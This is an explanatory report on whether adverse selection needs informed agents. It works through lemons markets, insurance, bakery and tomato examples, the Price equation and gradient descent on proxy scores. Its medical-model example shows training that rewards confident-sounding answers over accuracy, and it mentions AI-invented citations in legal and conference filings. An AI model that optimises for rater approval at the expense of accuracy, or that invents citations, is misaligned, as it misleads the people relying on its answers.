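# Whether adverse selection needs informed, strategic agents or can arise from blind selection on proxies

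## What adverse selection is, and what the question asks

Adverse selection is a loss of quality in a market that occurs because one side of a deal knows something the other side cannot see. The standard example is the used car. Someone who has driven a car for two years knows whether it starts on cold mornings and what the garage found last spring, but a buyer looking at it on a forecourt does not. Most of the modern theory descends from the economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper "The Market for 'Lemons'", whose title uses American slang for bad cars.

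Since buyers cannot tell good cars from bad, cars that look alike all sell for the same price, and buyers will pay only what a car of average quality is worth to them. That price is attractive to owners of lemons but too low for many owners of good cars, who keep them. The average car still for sale is then worse than before. Buyers realize this and offer less, so the owners of the next-best cars drop out too. This cycle is called unravelling. It can stop partway, with some trade surviving at low quality. It can also continue until nobody trades, even where, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, both sides would have been happy to make a deal on a particular car.

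The used-car market can decline without anyone lying, because the decline comes from owners of good cars leaving the market, which cheats no one. On Akerlof's account, it requires sellers to know more than buyers, not just a lack of information. Siegelman (2024) explains in *Risky Business* that some new cars are lemons too, but the dealer and the buyer are equally unable to tell which. The problem starts once an owner has learned about the car by using it and the next buyer has not.

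In the usual account, adverse selection depends on what sellers know. This report asks whether it has to. People often choose things by a measurable proxy for the quality they want, and some of this selection happens in blind processes, such as the training of an AI model. It is not obvious whether quality also declines in those processes, where nobody has private information or decides to leave.

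### The insurers' phrase

Insurers had the idea long before economists did. Financial History (2011) dates general use of the term to the late 19th century at the earliest, but quotes an 1852 warning from the Kentucky Mutual Insurance Company, which told its agents to be careful with applications because people in poor health, or worried about their health, are naturally more likely to apply. A 1905 treatise pictured the medical examiner at an entrance gate, without whom the weakest lives would be the first to come in. Siegelman, who quotes the treatise, thinks the exact origin of the phrase is hard to pin down, but says in *Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets* (2004) that insurers coined it to describe how customers use private knowledge of their own riskiness when deciding whether to buy, and that Akerlof borrowed it from them. Baker's *Containing the Promise of Insurance* also describes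 adverse selection as an old insurance concept that economists adopted, formalised and generalised.

Insurance turns the car market round. The hidden quality now belongs to the buyer, and the price climbs where the price of used cars fell. Someone who knows he will die tomorrow finds life insurance at the average rate a wonderful bargain; someone who expects to reach ninety-five does not. If the healthy stay away, claims per customer go up, premiums follow, and more healthy people leave. Insurers call the extreme case a death spiral. (Siegelman's 2004 essay is sceptical that death spirals are a serious problem in practice.)

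"Adverse" here means adverse to the insurer, and some economists have grown uneasy with the word. Siegelman describes a shift in terminology from "adverse selection" to "selection markets", which Liran Einav and Amy Finkelstein began about fifteen years before he wrote. One reason was that the old phrase can sound like criticism of customers for behaving sensibly. Another was that researchers repeatedly found the opposite pattern, "advantageous selection", in which the safest people buy the most cover.

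### Three grades of knowing

Two current definitions of adverse selection would give different answers to the question. Cohen and Siegelman (2010), in *Testing for Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets*, say that adverse selection exists when buyers have information about their risk that insurers lack *and* use it in deciding what to buy. This definition settles the question without evidence, because it requires informed buyers. The textbook chapter *The Lemons Problem and Adverse Selection* instead defines adverse selection as a situation in which a market's characteristics lead to more low-quality goods and fewer high-quality ones on sale. The chapter's own example depends on buyers who cannot tell the difference, but its definition does not mention what anyone knows, so answering the question under it requires evidence from actual markets.

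It helps to split "knowing" into three.

The weakest grade is **dependence**, in which behaviour varies with the hidden quality for any reason. Advantageous selection may be an example. On one explanation, very cautious people both take great care and willingly pay for insurance, so buying insurance is correlated with low risk even if none of the buyers has compared their own risk with the average. Similarly, if an insurer leaves leaflets in hospital waiting rooms, sick people will pick up more of them than healthy people do, without needing to calculate anything.

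The next grade is **representation**, in which the agent has information about the hidden quality but need not use it. For example, a man may have had a worrying scan that his insurer has not seen. If he buys the policy his employer's form offers by default, he reaches only this grade, because the scan did not affect his choice. Cohen and Siegelman list policyholders' failure or inability to use their private information among the reasons adverse selection is absent from some markets.

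**Strategic use** means that the agent plans with the information, as when the man buys extra cover *because of* the scan. It doesn't require deceit. An owner who keeps a good car because she knows it is worth more than the offer is also planning with what she knows.

These grades are not quite rungs on a ladder. Strategic use requires representation, but representation can exist without any effect on behaviour, and dependence can exist where nobody represents anything. This matters for reading evidence, because the standard test in insurance picks up dependence only. Cohen and Siegelman give it as a regression:

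$$\text{Risk}_i = \alpha + \beta\,\text{Coverage}_i + \gamma X_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\text{Risk}_i$ is policyholder $i$'s actual losses, $\text{Coverage}_i$ is the amount of insurance they chose, and $X_i$ is everything the insurer could see and might have used to set the price. The error term $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. If $\beta$ is above zero, people with more coverage have higher losses on average than others who look the same to the insurer. The regression cannot show why they bought more.

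$\beta$ cannot even show whether the difference existed when people bought their insurance. A **hidden type** is a fixed property that the other side cannot see, such as a driver's poor eyesight. A **hidden action** is a choice that the other side cannot see, such as the driver's decision to stop locking the car once the insurer would pay for a theft. Economists call this second problem moral hazard. Both make well-insured people more expensive to insure, so both push $\beta$ up. The sharp distinction between them is modern. According to Baker, as Siegelman reports him, nineteenth-century insurers thought of moral hazard as bad character mixed with temptation.

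Divorce insurance can involve both hidden types and hidden actions. The Cato Institute's review of *Risky Business*, the 2023 book by Einav, Finkelstein and Ray Fisman that Siegelman's essay also discusses, describes WedLock, a policy that cost $1,900 a year and paid out $12,500 after four years at the earliest. A couple certain to divorce could pay $7,600 in premiums and collect $12,500. The book identifies two dangers: couples who already knew that their marriage was doomed, and schemers who planned to divorce. The first group hides a type, the state of the marriage when they signed, while the second hides something closer to an action. Both would be using what they know strategically. A third couple, who expect to divorce but buy the policy because the salesman is a cousin, would know their risk without using that knowledge strategically, and the insurer's records would not distinguish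 them from the first group.

### Choosing by a score

A chooser who cannot see the quality that matters usually relies on something visible. A shopper who wants tasty tomatoes, for example, picks the red ones. Colour is then a **proxy**, or score, which is an observable measure that stands in for a hidden quality. Insurers do this on a large scale. *Economic Effects of Risk Classification Bans* (Dionne and Rothschild, 2014) describes risk classification as using observable characteristics to group people with similar expected claims and to set their premiums.

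A chooser may also ignore a proxy it can see. Cohen and Siegelman cite work by Finkelstein and Poterba, who found that British insurers did not use customers' addresses to set prices, although address helps predict how long people live. If people in districts with longer life expectancy buy more annuities (contracts that pay an income until death), the insurer ends up with costlier customers, even though it knows their addresses and they have no private information about them.

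**Gradient descent**, the usual way of training an AI model, also uses a score. A model has a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, that determine how it behaves. Training repeatedly changes them, each time in the direction that most improves the score. This is like someone who keeps nudging every knob on an old radio in whichever direction reduces the hiss, without knowing what is inside. Whether the programme is worth hearing affects the adjustments only if it happens to affect the hiss.

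This is a clear example of **blind selection**, meaning selection by a process that represents neither the hidden quality nor any plan to exploit it. Even though the process is blind, a model it produces might well represent many things, including facts about how its trainers score it.

Choosing by what one can measure differs from what econometricians call "selection on observables", though the two sound alike. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a job-training course raises pay. Simply comparing people who enrol with people who do not is unreliable, because the two groups differ in other ways. But if enrolment is as good as random among people of the same age, schooling and previous earnings, the researcher can compare people who match on those traits. "Selection on observables" is the assumption that, among people with the same measured traits, nothing unmeasured that affects pay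 also affects who enrols.

This report uses "selection on observables" in its plain sense, meaning that a shopper, an insurer or a training procedure selects by what it can measure. Selecting this way guarantees nothing about the qualities left unmeasured. Selection in a single market can fit the plain sense without meeting the econometric assumption. An insurer that sets premiums by age and smoking status is selecting on observables in the plain sense, but the econometric assumption fails if customers of the same age and smoking status buy more cover because of symptoms they haven't disclosed.

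Selecting on a proxy can cause two problems that are easily mistaken for one. Suppose a seed company saves seed every year from its reddest tomatoes, hoping that red ones taste better. Twenty years later, the tomatoes may taste worse than they did at the start. This is **degradation**, in which hidden quality falls below its level before selection. Or the tomatoes may taste a little better and look much redder, but colour no longer helps to tell a sweet tomato from a dull one. This is **divergence**, in which the proxy becomes a worse guide to the hidden quality, whether or not that quality falls.

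Degradation can also happen without divergence. On the used-car lot, buyers could never judge a car's hidden faults from its looks, but the cars on sale have got worse. So evidence that a score has stopped tracking what people want does not by itself show that they are getting less of it. Two facts about any model or experiment therefore bear on the question: which grade of knowing the result required, and whether the result was degradation or only divergence.

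### The empty restaurant

Some writers would extend the term "adverse selection" well beyond insurance and used cars. *Toward a Broader Conception of Adverse Selection* (Heicklen, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives several everyday cases. A traveller is choosing between two diners that look identical from the street. One is full, so the traveller eats at the other, and the food is mediocre. A packed train arrives with one empty carriage, which turns out to have broken air conditioning and a filthy floor. A friend takes a sweet from a communal bowl without being told which flavour to choose, and throws over a banana one, because people have been eating the other flavours.

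Heicklen's thesis is milder than these examples make it sound. He holds that a trade open to you is probably worse than it naively seemed, because other people have passed it up or are keen to be on the other side. The trade may still be good, just as eating at the second diner may still be better than going hungry. The traveller's estimate of the diner has dropped, which is neither degradation nor divergence.

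Several commenters objected to the term "adverse selection." One argued that it requires unequal information, that the train has none, and that a service rations space through decay and crowding when nobody sets a proper price for it. This seems wrong about the empty carriage because, as another commenter replied, the passengers squeezed into the other carriages probably know something about it that a newcomer doesn't.

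A better objection is that adverse selection, in the economists' sense, means some types drop out of the market and society loses by it. Insurers who cannot tell customers apart quote an average price, low-risk customers refuse it, and deals that would have suited both sides never happen. When a traveller sees empty tables, draws the obvious conclusion and adjusts, nobody has dropped out. A third commenter noticed that the good things also disappear for opposite reasons, in a lemons market because their owners will not sell and in Heicklen's cases because somebody has already taken them.

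Defenders replied that the examples share a real pattern. In each, a naive person assumes that whatever is on offer is a random draw, while a wiser person asks why it is still available.

The objectors seem to be right about the term. It has a technical meaning that people rely on, and some of Heicklen's other cases already have a name, the winner's curse (the tendency of whoever wins an auction to have overestimated the prize). But the causal question remains whatever we call these cases, and the broad definition doesn't settle it either. Heicklen's introduction to the series of posts, *Adverse Selection*, drops the market but still puts "information asymmetries" at the centre.

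For this reason, the bowl of sweets is the most useful example. The people who emptied it knew which flavours they liked. But if they were replaced by a vending machine with a faulty arm that couldn't grip yellow wrappers, the last customer would still get banana, even though the machine cannot detect flavour and nobody set it up to cheat anyone. A link between removal and quality is enough to make the leftovers bad, whether it comes from people's taste or a faulty arm. This requires only dependence, not the other two grades. It is not yet a lemons problem, because no price falls in response to the removals and drives out the next-best sweets.

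## The lemons model when sellers do not know their own quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which founded the theory, contains a numerical example simple enough that we can remove the sellers' knowledge and see what changes. One group of people owns all the cars, whose quality $q$ is spread evenly from 0 (worthless) to 2, and values each car at $q$. A second group has no cars and values each one at $1.5q$. Every car is therefore worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, so if everyone could see quality, every car could be sold in a way that left both sides better off.

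Suppose that owners know $q$ and buyers do not. At a price $p$, an owner sells only if the car is worth no more than $p$ to her. If the price is 1, the cars on sale run from 0 to 1 and average 0.5. At any price up to 2 their average quality is $p/2$, so the most a buyer will pay for one of them is

$$1.5 \times \frac{p}{2} = 0.75p.$$

A higher price brings out better cars, but at any price up to 2, the average car for sale is worth only three-quarters of the price to a buyer. Above 2, every car is for sale, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer, so nobody trades at any price. Autor (2004), in *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*, does the same calculation with paintings, where each extra dollar on the price adds only 75 cents to what the average painting for sale is worth to a buyer.

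Akerlof then considers a case in which sellers know no more than buyers about each car's quality. An owner values her car at the average, 1, and accepts any price above that, while buyers offer up to 1.5. Every car sells if the buyers have enough money between them, and each sale produces an average gain of half a unit. Some buyers still get lemons, but the lemons do not harm the market. The same holds if buyers and sellers have opinions about particular cars, as long as they share those opinions.

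Kartik and Zhong (2019), in *Lemonade from Lemons*, reach the same result in a more general setting, where a seller names a price for a single object. No gain from trade is lost if both sides know what the object is worth or if neither side knows anything.

In the example, the owners' knowledge affected the market only by making the good cars leave and the bad ones stay. Owners who don't know their cars' quality can't sort themselves this way, but something other than knowledge might do the sorting for them. Adverse selection therefore might not need informed sellers, although the example looks like strong evidence that it does, since poor information did no harm until one side knew less than the other.

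### When only some sellers know

Sellers' knowledge of quality is not enough by itself to cause a lemons problem. In another of Autor's examples, owners know whether their car is good or a lemon. A good car is worth \$2,000 to a buyer and \$1,600 to its owner, while a lemon is worth \$1,000 to a buyer and \$800 to its owner. If four cars in ten are lemons, the average car is worth \$1,600 to a buyer, which is just enough for owners of good cars to sell. If half are lemons, the average drops to \$1,500, owners of good cars do not sell, and only lemons trade.

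Real sellers presumably fall between perfect knowledge and none. Kessler (2001), in *Revisiting the Lemons Market*, studied a used-car market in which some sellers know less than the rest about their own cars. More ignorance among sellers can make the market work better or worse, depending on the gains from trade and how good the sellers' information is on average. An earlier version with the same title (Kessler, 1996) described the relationship as nonmonotonic in general, meaning that it can change direction as the number of uninformed sellers grows.

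Autor's car prices can illustrate how that might happen, though the arithmetic is not Kessler's. If half the cars are lemons, an owner who doesn't know whether hers is one will want at least \$1,200, the average of \$1,600 and \$800.

- If every owner knows, the lemons sell and the good cars do not, so 50% of cars change hands.
- If one owner in five is ignorant, trade falls to 40%. The ignorant owners refuse the \$1,000 that buyers will pay for a lemon, including those who have one. A price of \$1,200 would tempt them, but the mixture of cars on sale would then be worth only about \$1,167 to a buyer.
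- If one owner in four is ignorant, the mixture is worth \$1,200, and up to 62.5% of cars can sell.
- If nobody knows, they all sell.

When we move from the second case to the first, some owners learn about their cars, which widens the information gap between sellers and buyers, yet trade goes up. In *Information and the Market for Lemons*, Levin (2001) found that greater inequality of information need not reduce the gains from trade. When sellers know more, their willingness to sell is a worse sign of quality, which lowers demand. But their knowledge can also change how many of them offer to sell, and the volume of trade depends on which effect is larger. Giving *buyers* better information always improves trade, as long as demand falls when the price rises.

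So the amount of private information in a market is a poor guide to how badly the market will do, because the outcome depends on how that information affects people's behavior.

### Choosing whether to look

These models fix whether an owner knows her car's quality. *Knowing your Lemon before you Dump It* (Pavan and Tirole, 2025) instead lets the seller choose how much to find out. She investigates, then decides whether to offer the car. The buyer sees the offer but not the investigation, and bases his price on what he infers from the offer.

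Akerlof's numbers give an idea of what this does. If buyers believe that no owner has looked into her car, they pay 1.5. An inspection would then help an owner only if it revealed a quality above 1.5, in which case she would keep the car. On average that is worth about 0.06 to her. If buyers believe instead that half the owners have looked, they expect some of the best cars to be missing, and pay about 1.29. At that price an ignorant owner runs a bigger risk of giving away a good car, and the same inspection is worth about 0.125. An inspection costing 0.1 would be a waste of money in the first market and a sensible purchase in the second. (These figures, too, are an illustration.)

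Buyers' suspicion that sellers know something about quality can give sellers a reason to learn it. Pavan and Tirole call this expectation conformity. In the version of their model closest to Akerlof's, it appears when the gains from trade are large. When the gains are small, the price is too low for an ignorant owner to sell, so only informed owners sell, and further learning does not affect the price.

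Sellers can be worse off when buyers think they know the quality of their goods, even if acquiring that knowledge is free. A seller can therefore benefit from appearing not capable enough or too busy to have investigated, while proof of how much research she has done is mostly useless to her.

Pavan and Tirole find that a market can fail even when nobody has learned anything. Buyer and seller both know that a trade would benefit them, and neither knows more than the other about the object. But the buyer doesn't expect an offer, so if one arrives he suspects that the seller has secretly discovered a fault, and he names a low price. The seller foresees this, so she neither investigates nor offers the object. Such outcomes can exist alongside others in which the same object trades with certainty.

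This shows that a market can break down without informed agents, but hardly without strategic ones, since the seller stays away because of what she expects the buyer to think she might have done. The failure also differs from the one in the used-car market, where good cars leave and bad ones stay, because here no cars are offered for sale at all.

### Bakeries that fail without knowing why

It is possible to remove the strategy as well. The following market is a constructed example, and no real one is so simple.

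Suppose a loaf costs a bakery $q$ to make, with $q$ spread evenly from 0 to 2 across many bakeries. More expensive flour and slower proving make better bread, so $q$ also measures quality, and customers value a loaf at $1.5q$. They cannot tell loaves apart in the shop, but they know the average quality from experience, so every loaf sells for 1.5 times that average. Each bakery follows the recipe it inherited and sells at the going price until it runs out of money. No bakery knows how its bread compares with the others'.

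At first the average quality is 1 and the price is 1.5. A quarter of the bakeries spend more than that on each loaf, and go bankrupt. The survivors' costs run from 0 to 1.5 and average 0.75, so the price falls to 1.125, which bankrupts a quarter of those that remain. If $p_t$ is the price in round $t$, then

$$p_{t+1} = 1.5 \times \frac{p_t}{2} = 0.75\,p_t.$$

| Round | Bakeries still trading | Average quality | Price |
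|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 56% | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 42% | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| 11 | 6% | 0.06 | 0.08 |

The factor of 0.75 is the same as in the used-car market because, in both cases, anything whose $q$ is above the price leaves. The calculation is the same whether an owner withdrew it or a bailiff removed the ovens. The result is both degradation and unravelling.

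In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued that competition keeps the firms that make a profit, whether the profit came from foresight or luck. Selection by solvency can therefore favor efficient firms even if no manager calculates well, but in the bread market it removes the best bakers.

*Adverse Selection with Quality Variance* (Zhang, Zhou and Sun, 2026) gives the general form of this calculation. Buyers pay up to $\xi$ times the average quality, and goods of higher quality than that leave in each round. In the bread market, $\xi = 1.5$. If qualities are spread evenly upward from zero, each round multiplies the average by $\xi/2$, so the average keeps falling unless buyers pay more than twice the average.

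A minimum standard changes the outcome. If the lowest quality allowed is $q_0$, and $\xi$ is between 1 and 2, an evenly spread market settles at an average of

$$\frac{q_0}{2-\xi}.$$

Suppose an inspector closes every bakery with a $q$ below 0.2. Average quality then falls from 1.1 to 0.4 and stops there. Some bakeries survive, including some that are better than the inspector requires.

The spread of quality also limits how far average quality can fall in one round. Zhang and colleagues prove that the fall is always smaller than $\sigma^2/((\xi-1)\bar{q})$, where $\bar{q}$ is the current average and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of individual goods' quality around it. In the first round of the bread market, this upper bound is 0.67 and the actual fall is 0.25.

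They derive their threshold of two for a market already close to the bottom, so it does not hold for every market. If nearly all the loaves had a quality between 0.9 and 1.1, the price would be about 1.5 and every baker could pay her bills, even though 1.5 is well below two. The market unravels only if some goods are good enough, and so expensive enough to make, that a price based on average quality does not cover their cost.

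Zhang and colleagues assume that sellers know the exact quality of their own goods. But the calculation uses this assumption only to remove goods above the cut-off from the market, which bankruptcy would also do.

### What the bakeries need

Average quality falls only if better bread costs more to make. If cost were unrelated to quality, the first round would still bankrupt a quarter of the bakeries, but their bread would be no better on average than the rest. The average loaf would be as good as before, so the price would stay at 1.5 and the failures would stop. If good bread were cheaper to make, perhaps because careful bakers waste less, the same bankruptcies would remove the worst loaves and the average would rise. The outcome depends on how quality and survival vary together, and the next section gives the general rule.

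Kartik and Zhong make the corresponding distinction for a market where the buyer knows more than the seller. Selection there is adverse if the buyers who value the good most cost the most to supply, and favourable if they cost the least, even though buyers know just as much in both cases.

Customers must also be unable to reward a better loaf. If they could see quality, each loaf would sell for up to $1.5q$, which is more than it cost to make, and no baker would have to fail. Since they can't, a baker who uses good butter pays the whole cost, while the benefit goes mainly to bakers in general through slightly higher average quality. Akerlof says this is why sellers in such markets have an incentive to offer poor goods.

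Unequal goods can also sell at a single price when their quality is not hidden, however. Akerlof compares used cars with Gresham's law, the old saying that bad money drives out good. People spend their worn or debased coins and keep the sound ones because both buy the same amount in the shops. He adds that the comparison is incomplete, since used-car buyers cannot judge quality, while with coins both buyer and seller presumably can. The coins have the same value in trade because their exchange rate is fixed.

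The bakery example still depends on some knowledge of quality, because customers learn from experience that the average loaf has got worse and lower the price they pay. If they never noticed and kept paying 1.5, a quarter of the bakeries would fail, and average quality would drop from 1 to 0.75 and stay there. Blind exit is therefore enough for degradation, but the market unravels only if the price also follows the quality of the remaining bakeries.

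### Does a failing bakery have private information?

An economist could fairly object that the bakeries do have private information, since customers cannot see what a bakery spends on a loaf, and the bakery's survival depends on that spending. In a formal model, private information often means little more than a "type" for each player and a rule for what each type does. The rule "leave if $q$ is above $p$" is written the same way whether an owner decides to leave or runs out of cash.

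The objection is correct, but accepting it concedes only dependence, the weakest of the three grades of knowing. Whether a bakery exits depends on a quality that its customers cannot observe. A baker who keeps accounts also represents her own costs, but not how good her bread is compared with other bakers'. She may think it is the worst in town. Nobody in the example uses such information strategically. If dependence alone counts as private information, then adverse selection always requires private information, but the term also applies to a vending machine that cannot grip yellow wrappers.

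The higher grades still make a practical difference. Owners who plan ahead withdraw before they lose anything, so an informed market can close at once, while the bakeries' market closes only as one group after another goes bust. Planning can also solve the problem, as in Autor's example of owners of paintings who can get a free and trustworthy appraisal. Those with the best paintings get one, which makes buyers suspicious of any painting without one. The owners of the next-best paintings then get theirs appraised, until everyone except perhaps the owner of the very worst painting has a certificate. If an appraisal costs \$5,000, it is worth buying only for paintings that their owners value at \$10,000 or more, and the others don't sell.

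That process depends on sellers knowing they have something worth proving. A baker who follows her recipe until the money runs out will not think of sending a loaf to be judged. So strategic sellers can both cause a lemons problem and get a market out of one, whereas blind exit can only cause it. Later sections use market experiments and insurance data to examine how much real sellers and customers know.

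### A claimed case: careful work and generated text

Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, argues that something like the bread market already exists for research, writing and other skilled work. "Human temporal learning" means knowledge that people build by working on a problem over a long time. Generative models, the AI systems that produce text and images, can now imitate the look of work based on this knowledge at almost no cost, but telling the imitation from the real work takes an expert's time. Once checking costs more than it is worth, editors and platforms pay the same for both, and people who spent years learning can no longer cover their costs.

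The formal model resembles Akerlof's. Let $q_H$ be the value of careful work and $q_L$ the value of quick work, and let $\lambda$ be the share of careful work in the pool. An evaluator who does not check pays the average:

$$\bar{p} = \lambda q_H + (1-\lambda) q_L$$

Careful producers leave when $\bar{p}$ is less than their cost, $c_H$. Their departure lowers $\lambda$, which lowers $\bar{p}$ again.

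In a made-up example, a careful article is worth 10 and costs 7 to write, while a generated one is worth 4 and costs 1. An editor who can't tell them apart pays the average value for each. With 100 careful articles and 50 generated ones, the average is 8, which covers the careful writers' costs. If the number of generated articles rises to 150, the average falls to 6.4, the careful writers stop writing, and the pay drops to 4. The careful articles were still worth 10, so an editor who could identify them would have kept paying for them.

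Cao states that producers observe their own type and choose whether to enter or leave, but as with the bakeries, the conclusion does not depend on this. A researcher whose grant has run out leaves whether or not she knows her work was better than the rest. Cao also says the process requires no deception or badly behaved AI, and the equations support this.

They give less support to the claim that better AI makes matters worse. Cao argues that as models become more reliable, their work gets harder to tell from careful human work, so evaluators give up checking. That may be so, but better generated articles also raise the average. If they were worth 6 instead of 4, the pool of 100 careful and 150 generated articles would average 7.6, and the careful writers would survive. Whether improvement helps or hurts them depends on which effect is larger, which can't be determined from the model.

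The low production cost of generated work reduces the reward only by increasing the quantity of such work, because that cost does not appear in the formula for $\bar{p}$. Cao also describes careful producers competing on price with output that costs almost nothing to make. That danger is real, but it is ordinary undercutting and could happen even in a market where buyers can see the quality of what they are buying.

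Checking might become more worthwhile as generated work arrives. An editor gains little by examining each submission when nearly all are careful, but more when half are not. Cao allows for this in an appendix, but the main argument holds the proportion of careful work fixed. The examples from law fit the more hopeful possibility that people will check more. Cao reports that after courts punished lawyers for filing citations that an AI had invented, lawyers began to check, because the consequences of a mistake now outweighed the effort of checking.

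Most of the evidence Cao collects concerns the volume of work and the failure of checks. By one estimate, the share of AI-modified text in computer science abstracts rose from 2.4% before ChatGPT to 22.5%. Papers reporting simple statistical associations from one American health database became about 47 times as frequent. In a sample of 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, at least 50 contained invented citations that three to five reviewers had missed.

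These figures suggest that checking is under strain, but none measures how many careful producers have left. The closest measure of exit is a 2025 estimate that employment of early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to others. Employment of experienced workers, who have the most accumulated learning, held steady in those occupations. Cao attributes the pattern to a separate process, in which AI takes over junior tasks and fewer people gain the experience to become experts. That could do lasting damage, but it isn't evidence that a pooled reward drives out the best producers.

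The closest match to a lemons market is a small case, the open-source software project cURL, which used to pay people who reported security flaws. About a fifth of the reports it received in 2025 were AI-generated, according to Cao, and only about 5% of all reports were valid. The maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the payments at the end of January 2026. Much as the bakers did, people who find real flaws lost their reward because other people's reports were poor. This does not show that they have stopped reporting flaws.

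Video and music platforms fit the model least well, though Cao puts them at the most advanced stage of decline. They reward watch time, clicks and shares, and YouTube says that labelling a video as AI-made does not limit its audience or its eligibility to earn money. But each video earns according to the attention it gets. A thousand dull videos may take some of its viewers, but they do not lower its pay by dragging down an average, as bad loaves lowered the price of good ones. A careful film-maker can still go out of business if care costs money and doesn't keep viewers watching longer, because the platform scores her videos on the attention they get.

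## What choosing by a score does to quality the score misses

Quality in the bread market fell because the bakeries that failed were, on average, better than the ones that survived. The population geneticist George Price published the general rule in 1970. He was writing about natural selection, but the rule applies whenever some kinds of a thing become more common than others.

Suppose variant $i$ makes up a share $x_i$ of a population and has hidden quality $q_i$. Let $w_i$ be its reproductive weight, meaning the number of copies that each of its members leaves in the next round, and let $\bar{w}$ be the average weight. In the next round variant $i$ has a share of $x_i w_i/\bar{w}$. Working out the new average quality and subtracting the old one, $\bar{q}$, gives

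$$\Delta\bar{q} = \frac{\sum_i x_i w_i q_i}{\bar{w}} - \bar{q} = \frac{\text{Cov}(w,q)}{\bar{w}}.$$

Average quality rises if the variants that leave more copies tend to be better, which makes the covariance, $\text{Cov}(w,q)$, positive, and falls if they tend to be worse, which makes it negative.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) gives the equation's derivation, including the second term, which covers differences between parents and offspring. A sweet tomato may have bland offspring, and a baker who survives the first round may switch to cheaper flour. The covariance captures selection among hidden types, and the second term captures hidden actions like the baker's.

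In a market, a seller who stays has a weight of 1 and a seller who leaves has a weight of 0. With these weights, the rule gives the change in average quality as the share of sellers who leave, multiplied by the stayers' average quality minus the leavers'. In the first round, a quarter of the bakeries left. Their average quality was 1.75, against 0.75 for those that stayed, so the change was $0.25 \times (0.75 - 1.75) = -0.25$, which is the fall from 1 to 0.75 in the earlier table.

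### Two fields of tomatoes

Choosing by a score works the same way. Suppose the seed company from the first section grows equal numbers of three tomato varieties in each of two fields and saves seed in proportion to redness. The varieties in one field look the same as those in the other but taste different.

| Redness | Share before | Share after | Sweetness, field A | Sweetness, field B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
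| 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |

Average sweetness starts at 2 in both fields. In field A it falls to 1.67, because the covariance is $-2/3$ and the average weight is 2. In field B it rises to 2.33. The company followed the same procedure in both fields and knew nothing about sweetness in either.

Average redness rises from 2 to 2.33 in both fields. It could not have fallen, because when $q$ is the score, the covariance becomes the score's variance, which is never negative. Harris derives this as a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which holds when offspring match their parents. A company that recorded only redness would therefore see the same progress in both fields.

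The rule covers one round at a time. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) notes that the equation has too little information to follow selection through several rounds, since each round changes the shares and therefore the covariance. In field A, average sweetness falls to 1.43 in the second season. If the company keeps selecting, the average approaches 1, the sweetness of the reddest variety, and falls no further unless a worse variety appears.

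A covariance can have any cause. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) notes that a trait may covary with reproductive success because it causes that success, because success causes the trait, or because a third factor causes both. A plant that puts more sugar into pigment, for example, might have less to spare. The negative covariance in the car market arises because owners of good cars know what their cars are worth, while bankruptcy is enough to create one among the bakeries. Knowledge affects average quality only by changing who stays or who multiplies, and other things can change that too.

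### One model instead of many varieties

Gradient descent usually changes a single model repeatedly instead of selecting from a population. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, shows how the two processes are connected. As the variants in a population become more alike, the statistical relationship between their traits and their success becomes a gradient, which is a list of slopes, each giving how much the score would change if one parameter increased slightly.

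Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters, $S(\theta)$ its score and $Q(\theta)$ its hidden quality. A training step of size $\eta$ changes the parameters by $\eta\nabla S$, where $\nabla S$ is the gradient of the score. For a small step, the change in hidden quality is approximately

$$\Delta Q \approx \nabla Q \cdot \Delta\theta = \eta\,\nabla S \cdot \nabla Q.$$

The dot stands for the inner product, found by multiplying the two slopes for each parameter and adding up the results. The step improves quality if the total is positive and worsens it if the total is negative.

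Suppose a model that answers medical questions has two parameters, one that makes it check more facts and one that makes it sound more confident. Each unit of checking raises the score by 1, and each unit of confidence raises it by 2 because the raters like confident answers. Each unit of checking raises quality by 3, but each unit of confidence lowers it by 2. The inner product of the two gradients is $1 \times 3 + 2 \times (-2) = -1$. A gradient step on the score with step size 0.1 increases checking by 0.1 and confidence by 0.2, so the score rises by 0.5 and quality falls by 0.1, even though the model checks more facts. If each unit of confidence lowered quality by only 1, the inner product would be $+1$ and the same step would raise quality by 0.1.

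Training software calculates $\nabla S$. Nobody calculates $\nabla Q$, since that would require a measure of the hidden quality, but it still exists. So quality can fall even if neither the software nor the model has any information about it. If a model came to represent its raters' tastes and tailor its outputs to them, the gradients could change, but the formula would still apply.

In a breeding population, selection cannot act on a trait that does not vary, so the slopes have to be weighted by the traits' variances and covariances. If $M$ is the matrix of these, the selection term for a tightly clustered population is approximately $\nabla w^{\top} M\,\nabla Q/\bar{w}$. Plain gradient descent corresponds to treating every parameter as equally variable and uncorrelated with the rest.

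### What noise does by itself

In field A, the score worked against quality. Many real scores are only inaccurate, and choosing by an inaccurate score does not necessarily do harm, even eventually.

Suppose a judge's score for a loaf is its quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. If a shop takes the top tenth of loaves by score, their scores average 2.48 above the mean and their quality averages 1.24 above it. Choosing by score therefore raises quality, but only half as much as it raises the score, and the rest of the apparent advantage is luck. The score is also a worse guide within the chosen group, where its correlation with quality is 0.38, compared with 0.71 among all the loaves.

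Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this the regressional effect and regard it as unavoidable with any inexact measure. They add that, with normal noise, selection still yields better items than no selection would.

Heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve, is more harmful. If a clerk sometimes types a few extra zeros when entering a loaf's score, a shop that takes anything above 8 out of 10 will still get mostly good bread. But a shop that requires a score above 1,000 will get only loaves with mistyped scores, and its bread will be average.

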